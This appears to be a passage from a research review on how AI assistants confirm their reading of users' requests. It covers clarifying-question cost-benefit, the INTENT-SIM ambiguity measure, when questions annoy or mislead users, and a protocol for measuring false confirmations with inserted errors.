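A user may also notice an error more easily when the AI presents its interpretation in a different form. In *Graphing the Everyday*, Jayasiriwardene, Mountford and colleagues (2026) had 16 people describe their daily routine to a voice assistant that was looking for good times to suggest a walk. They then showed each person a written summary, a diagram of how the assistant had steered the conversation, and a graph of the events, places and free time it had recorded.

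People found errors in the graph that they hadn't noticed while talking. It stored "office" and "workplace" as two places. It also listed one person as free from 2 to 6, though they had told the assistant that they started studying at 2 pm. The assistant was designed to confirm what it had understood before the conversation ended, but that step evidently didn't catch every error.

The graph may have helped because it showed conclusions the assistant had drawn as well as words it had heard. Nobody had said "I'm free from 2 to 6", so a playback of the person's own statements might not have included it. But the researchers had also asked people to look for mistakes, so some of the improvement may have come from looking harder. They didn't compare the graph with a spoken summary under the same instructions.

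Jayasiriwardene and colleagues nevertheless recommend hiding the graph in everyday use, since few people would want to manage an AI's memory by hand. They suggest that the assistant instead state what it has inferred, such as a usual walk to the station at about 8 am, and ask whether that is right. This is much less work for the user and should be good enough for a simple fact like a departure time, but the study gives no evidence that it would reveal a missing event or a wrongly inferred free afternoon. As a compromise, the assistant could state the conclusion it intends to act on, for example "I'll suggest a walk at 3 pm because you seem to be free then."

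### When a question is worth asking

Every check takes some of the user's time, and most would find nothing wrong if the agent usually understands. Ignoring the cost of mistaken objections, the average benefit of a check is:

net benefit = chance of a misreading × share of misreadings the check catches × cost of a misreading − cost of asking

Suppose, with invented figures, that a yes-or-no check takes the user half a minute and catches 40% of misreadings, while a well-chosen example takes two minutes and catches 95%. The table shows how many minutes each would save on average.

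| Situation | Yes-or-no check | Well-chosen example |
|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of a misreading that costs 30 minutes | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 2% chance of a misreading that costs 30 minutes | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| 2% chance of a misreading that costs 10 hours | 4.3 | 9.4 |

In the second row, the agent should go ahead. In the third, it should ask the more demanding question even though it is almost certainly right. A fixed rule about confidence, such as asking whenever the agent is less than 90% sure, would fail in the third case because it doesn't account for how serious an error would be.

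An agent also has to estimate the chance of a misreading. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) proposed INTENT-SIM, in which a language model writes a clarifying question and generates ten answers that a user might give. The request is probably ambiguous if the answers differ in meaning, and there is little point in asking if they don't. For a sentence mentioning a "trunk", 60% of the simulated answers were about a car and 40% about a storage chest. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% meant awards won and 20% meant nominations.

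INTENT-SIM measures this spread with entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and highest when they split evenly. The trunk sentence has an entropy of 0.97 bits and the Grammy question 0.72, so an agent with time for only one question should ask about the trunk. The method also avoids some pointless questions about unlikely meanings, such as whether "She's from Boston" refers to Boston, Georgia.

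In tests on question answering, translation and logical inference, INTENT-SIM was the best of four methods in four of six comparisons, but its advantage was small. Its score for picking out the cases that a question would improve ranged from 0.50 to 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In its best result, asking about 30% of the requests achieved 49% of the improvement from asking about all of them. The tests used GPT-3 and Llama 2, which are now very old. Newer models may be better at imagining users' answers.

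INTENT-SIM can save users from unnecessary questions, but a low score doesn't show that the agent has understood. The imagined answers come from the same model that may have misunderstood the request. If the model misses a possible meaning, the answers will agree and the score will be too low to prompt a question, even though this is when a question would help most. Better models may reduce this problem but won't remove it.

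### When questions annoy or mislead

Repetition seems to have bothered participants in the routine study more than the number of questions. One participant with a fixed schedule had to answer the same question about three times and felt that the assistant didn't understand. Another said that "humans don't ask things twice." Participants who got stuck answering repeated questions wanted a conversation of two or three minutes, while others found the length perfect.

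A demanding check can also seem insulting. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* found seven studies of teach-back and reported that comprehension improved but satisfaction fell. Patients in one study found the method "condescending". Griffey and colleagues found no change in satisfaction, so the effect may depend on how staff ask. In Delft, teach-back added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to a conversation of just over three minutes. That is a modest delay for a patient but would be a long one for somebody asking an AI to rename a file.

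Some checks can save users at least as much work as they add. Participants who judged TiCoder's tests took slightly less time overall than those without tests (284 seconds against 328, a difference that could be due to chance), and they reported much less mental effort. Most of the benefit may come from the first question. When Fakhoury and colleagues simulated users who always answered correctly, one question raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of short programming problems from 67% to 82%, and four more raised it only to 84%. Real users make mistakes, so both gains would probably be smaller. Some of Zhong and colleagues' students, however, found the work boring, and a few questions required tedious arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456.

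Questions can also do harm. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' shopping study accepted more faulty recommendations after the assistant had asked about their preferences, perhaps because the questions made it seem more attentive. An AI may also fail to use the answer. In Zhang and Choi's translation tests, correct answers to clarifying questions raised GPT-3's accuracy from 50% to 86% but lowered the two Llama 2 models' accuracy from 50% to 43% and 41%. A user who has just cleared up an ambiguity has good reason to think the AI now understands, so a later mistake may be especially hard to catch.

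*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey of AI systems that write software tests, recommends asking developers when the expected behaviour is ambiguous and keeping their answers for later. It treats how to balance interrupting developers against leaving errors unresolved as an open question. Keeping the answers would at least avoid asking twice, provided the agent also records what the user was answering, since a preference about one list of numbers may not apply to another.

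### Measuring false confirmations with inserted errors

The most direct way to measure the false-confirmation rate is to insert wrong restatements on purpose, much as the choice-blindness and voting researchers inserted errors. For an AI agent, a study could work like this:

1. Participants bring a task of their own and record in detail what they want, including results they would reject. The evaluators then put this record out of sight, because voters with a written list caught far more errors than voters without one.
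2. The evaluators prepare a right restatement and a wrong one for each task. They draw the wrong ones from mistakes the system really makes. Fakhoury and colleagues took their faulty programs from a language model for this reason, instead of inserting bugs by hand.
3. A computer chooses at random which restatement each participant sees, and the agent asks for confirmation in its usual way.
4. The evaluators count how often participants confirm each kind and work out the likelihood ratio of a yes.
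5. The agent does nothing with a wrong restatement, even if the participant confirms it.
6. Afterwards, participants say whether anything had seemed wrong, which helps to separate people who missed an error from those who noticed it and kept quiet.

The errors need to vary, because a wrong date, a mistaken goal and a missing constraint test different things. An average over all three would depend mostly on how many of each the evaluators chose. The error rate also matters, because if half of the restatements are wrong, participants will soon become suspicious and check more carefully than they would at work. Their behaviour will be more natural if one in ten is wrong, but the evaluators will then need ten restatements for every inserted error.

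Consent creates a similar difficulty, because participants who know that the study is about false restatements will look for them. Evaluators can instead tell participants beforehand that the assistant will sometimes be wrong and that they will learn more about the study's purpose at the end. The warning may still make people more careful, and the study would then underestimate the false-confirmation rate. Slipping errors into the work of customers who haven't agreed to take part would avoid that problem, but it would deceive them and could damage something they care about.

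In the debriefing, evaluators should show participants each wrong restatement they saw, explain what was wrong with it, and delete anything the agent stored because of it. This matters because Strandberg and colleagues found that accepting an altered political answer could still affect people's opinions a week later. Participants should also be able to withdraw their data once they know what the study was for. They may feel foolish for having said yes, so it helps to tell them how common that is.

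The number of inserted errors determines how precise the result will be. For a 95% margin of error E, the usual formula is:

number of wrong restatements = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ E²

Here p is the false-confirmation rate. The required number of wrong restatements is largest when p is 50%. Even then, about 96 are enough for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and about 384 for a margin of 5 points.

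A sample of 96 would easily distinguish a system whose users confirm 60% of wrong restatements from one whose users confirm 5%, but it is less useful for estimating a low rate. If users confirmed 10 of 100 wrong restatements, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5.5% to 17.4%. If they also confirmed 95% of right restatements, the likelihood ratio of a yes could be anywhere from about 5 to 17.

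The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, which is true only if each comes from a different person. Some people approve almost everything, so eight answers from one person provide less evidence than one answer from each of eight people. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, a study that shows each participant eight wrong restatements needs 2.4 times as many answers as the formula gives (1 + 7 × 0.2), or about 230 from 29 people.

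The same method can compare two checks. Evaluators would need about 97 independent wrong restatements per check to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in false confirmations from 60% to 40%. They should also record how long each check takes and how often people give up, since a check that catches more errors may not be worth using if people abandon the task.

Tests of a check that offers several readings also need trials in which every reading is wrong and the correct answer is "none of these". Otherwise, the check could look excellent only because the evaluators always included the participant's real meaning, while an agent that has misunderstood a request will often leave it out.
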